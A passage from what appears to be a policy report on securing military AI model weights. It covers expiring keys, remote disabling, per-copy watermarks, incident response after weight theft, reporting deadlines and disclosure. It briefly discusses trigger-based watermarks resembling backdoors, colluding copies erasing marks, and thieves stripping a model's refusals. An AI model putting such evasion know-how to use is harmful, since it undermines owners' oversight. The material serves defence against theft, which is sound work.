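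Retrieval can also give a filtered model sensitive information, because the model can still use what is in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a provider could open a library of sensitive material to trusted users only. A field unit could add this material to its encrypted library, so a captor without the key would get a model that had never learned the subject. This should work for facts, such as the properties of a munition, but probably less well for a skill like analysing malicious code, which a model learns from many examples.

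### Expiring keys and remote switches

An owner can encrypt the weights and issue a key that works only for a limited time. Suppose a field laptop has to renew its key every seven days. If an enemy captures it, headquarters refuses the next renewal, and the laptop can no longer load the model after a week at most. Headquarters can also send a signed command that makes the laptop erase its key. This can be faster, but a laptop out of radio contact never receives the command, so expiry is more dependable.

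Expiry dates and remote disabling commands work only while the copy depends on the owner's hardware or servers. Keys bound to the hardware make that dependence harder to break. Neither method can affect a readable copy on another machine, such as one shared by torrent, so remote disabling is most useful against a stolen account or a locked device.

Expiry can also lock out a unit that has merely lost radio contact. A longer period before expiry would make this rarer but give a captor more time with an unlocked laptop.

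A remote switch is also a target. An enemy who stole the army's signing key could disable 1,000 laptops at once, perhaps at the start of an attack. The army can reduce this risk by requiring two officers to approve each command and by capping how many devices can be shut down in an hour. With a cap of five an hour, disabling all 1,000 would take more than eight days, long enough for someone to notice. The armed forces should hold the switch themselves, because a supplier that held it could use it in a dispute, which NSPM-11 forbids without the government's approval.

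### Marks that identify the copy

An owner who never added a watermark may still recognise a stolen model by its fingerprint, a set of features the model acquired in training. *SELF* (2025) notes that this works even for models already in circulation. But identical copies have identical fingerprints, so a fingerprint can't show which copy leaked. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) points out that a watermark shared by all copies doesn't identify the leaker either. Each copy therefore needs its own watermark if the owner is to trace a leak to its source.

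Brown and colleagues tested such a watermark in their January 2026 study of compression. They encoded a 128-bit label, long enough to record when and where a copy was made, and spread it across randomly chosen weights in one layer of the model. Adding it took a tenth of a second on a single chip, so an owner could give every server's copy a new label each day. After they fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens, fewer than 3% of the hidden bits had changed, and error correction recovered the whole label.

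This was a mild test, because the thief in the same study repairs a compressed model with a billion tokens of training, more than 800 times as much as this test used. Brown and colleagues also did not test whether someone could remove the mark deliberately. Fingerprints based on the weights become less reliable after long retraining or after someone cuts parts out of the network, according to *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026).

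An enemy who captures several laptops might combine their copies to make the marks harder to read. *BlackCATT* (2026) found that simple marks were not enough to prevent this, and tested a method designed to withstand it. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving changes to the model as separate abilities, so a buyer should ask for evidence of each.

Even a perfect mark identifies only which copy was stolen, not who took it. If the mark points to a server that 40 people could reach on the day of the theft, investigators still need the access log, and an outsider may have broken in without help from any of the 40. The owner also has to find the stolen model before checking it for a mark. The owner can easily examine a file posted on 4chan, but not a copy that an intelligence service runs inside its own building.

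An owner can check some watermarks without the model file, by asking the suspected copy a secret question and looking for a prearranged answer. Military buyers should be wary of these watermarks, because their testers treat a hidden response to a secret phrase as a sign of sabotage. A watermark in the weights avoids this problem.

### What to do after a theft

Suppose an agency has fine-tuned a model on 100,000 secret reports, and an alarm indicates that someone is sending its weights out of the building. The agency should first confirm that the alarm is real and find out how long the transfer has been going on. It should then cut the connection at once, even if its counterintelligence officers would like to watch the intruder. Watching may be worth the risk with a stolen account, but a thief who is copying weights gets closer to a working model every hour. Before engineers clean the machines,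 they should save the logs and a copy of the memory, because cleaning may destroy the evidence of what was taken.

If the file has appeared online, the agency or its supplier can ask websites to remove it. Meta sent copyright notices after the LLaMA leak, but these could not remove copies people had already downloaded. It is also unsettled whether copyright protects weights, and American law gives no copyright to works that government employees produce as part of their job. A takedown request also shows everyone that the file is genuine. Such requests still make sense for a commercial model because they keep casual users away. For a secret model that few people have noticed, a private request to the website would be safer.

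Next, the agency identifies which version the thief has, from the watermark, the logs or the file itself. It can do this only if it has archived every version it deployed. It also needs the archived copy of that version to assess the damage, since a newer version may have memorised different passages.

The assessment should begin with the secrets whose exposure could get someone killed. If an analyst can review 100 reports a day, ten analysts would need 100 working days to review all 100,000. But if 2,000 of the reports concern living informants, they could finish those in two days. Meanwhile, engineers can test the archived model for memorised passages and move the reports it reproduces to the top of the list. Reports that the tests miss could still be exposed, because the thief has more time to search than the engineers do.

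The agency then has to assess what the model can do and what the thief can learn from it about the agency's methods, such as which signs its analysts treat as a warning of an attack. It should judge the model with its refusals removed, since a thief could remove them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same approach for open-weight models.

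The agency needs to immediately tell the offices that supplied the reports, because they know which sources are in danger, and the company that made the base model, because its other customers may have the same weakness. The agency can then start changing what the thief may know. It can replace a password in minutes and a radio frequency in perhaps a day, but a war plan may take months to rewrite. It can't change an informant's past, so it may have to move the informant before it is certain that the name leaked.

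Finally, the agency looks for weaknesses that the thief could exploit with the model. Its testers should search the archived copy for inputs that cause errors, then try them on the model now in service. Retraining may not remove an error that comes from the base model, so the agency may have to switch to a different base model. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, the agency should use it to check its own networks before the thief does.

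A captured field laptop calls for a shorter version of the same response. The unit reports the loss, headquarters blocks the device, and a prepared list shows which documents and tuning data it held. After a break-in to an account on the unclassified network, investigators mainly need to read the log of what the intruder asked and opened, since no weights are missing.

### Who has to report, and how soon

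The White House memorandum NSPM-11 defines AI incident response as everything from preparation to recovery after an AI system suffers degraded performance or "data loss or spillage". Its public text doesn't mention copied weights, which is a weakness because copying may leave the system working normally with all its data in place. The text also sets no deadline for reporting a leak; those deadlines come from other rules.

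| Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US defence contractor, unclassified network | A cyber incident that affects protected defence information or certain critical work | 72 hours after discovery |
| US contractor with clearance, classified system | Any cyber incident on that system | Immediately |
| Large AI developer, California's SB 53 | Weight theft that causes death or injury, and some other serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
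| Large AI developer, New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | Much the same incidents | 72 hours |
| Developer that signed the EU's code of practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including copying of weights | 5 days for the first report |
| Company listed on a US stock exchange | A cyber incident that matters to investors | 4 business days after deciding that it does |

The contractor on the unclassified network must also preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days so that the Pentagon can assess the damage itself.

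Under these rules, a supplier may not have to tell the military when someone steals a commercial base model from its servers. The weights contain no defence information, so the Pentagon's 72-hour rule probably doesn't apply. California's rule doesn't apply either unless somebody gets hurt. A supplier that signed the European code would have to tell officials in Brussels within five days, but might not have to tell the Pentagon. The Pentagon can close this gap by requiring suppliers, in their contracts, to tell it within 72 hours if they suspect that someone has copied the weights on which a military version is based.

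A short reporting deadline doesn't help if discovery is late. Linwei Ding copied Google's files for about a year before the company noticed, and a contractor in that position could still meet a deadline that starts at discovery. Early reports may also be wrong. Fireworks corrected its first notice a month later. That is a reason to label the first report as preliminary and follow it with updates. An early report still lets the people at risk take precautions before the investigators are sure.

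### Disclosure or secrecy

Keeping the theft secret can be very useful, even though the thief already knows about it. If the owner announces it, other governments and criminals learn that there is a copy to buy, and the thief learns that the owner has noticed. The thief might then rush to use names or codes from the model before the agency can change them. For similar reasons, the US attorney general can let a listed company delay its public notice when disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

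Secrecy does more harm when it keeps a theft from people who could protect themselves. An ally that uses the same tuned model won't change its codes if nobody tells it about the theft, and the supplier's other customers won't check their own servers for the same intruder. Officials may also keep quiet to avoid embarrassment rather than out of caution, and the difference is hard to tell when the facts are secret.

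The agency should immediately and privately tell the affected offices, the supplier and any ally with the same model. It should also give the full account to an outside body, such as an inspector general or a congressional intelligence committee. It can delay telling the public until informants have moved and codes have changed. If officials have to justify the delay every 30 days, they are less likely to keep hiding the theft after the danger has passed. A company that has lost a purely commercial model has a weaker case for waiting, since its customers are the people who need to act.
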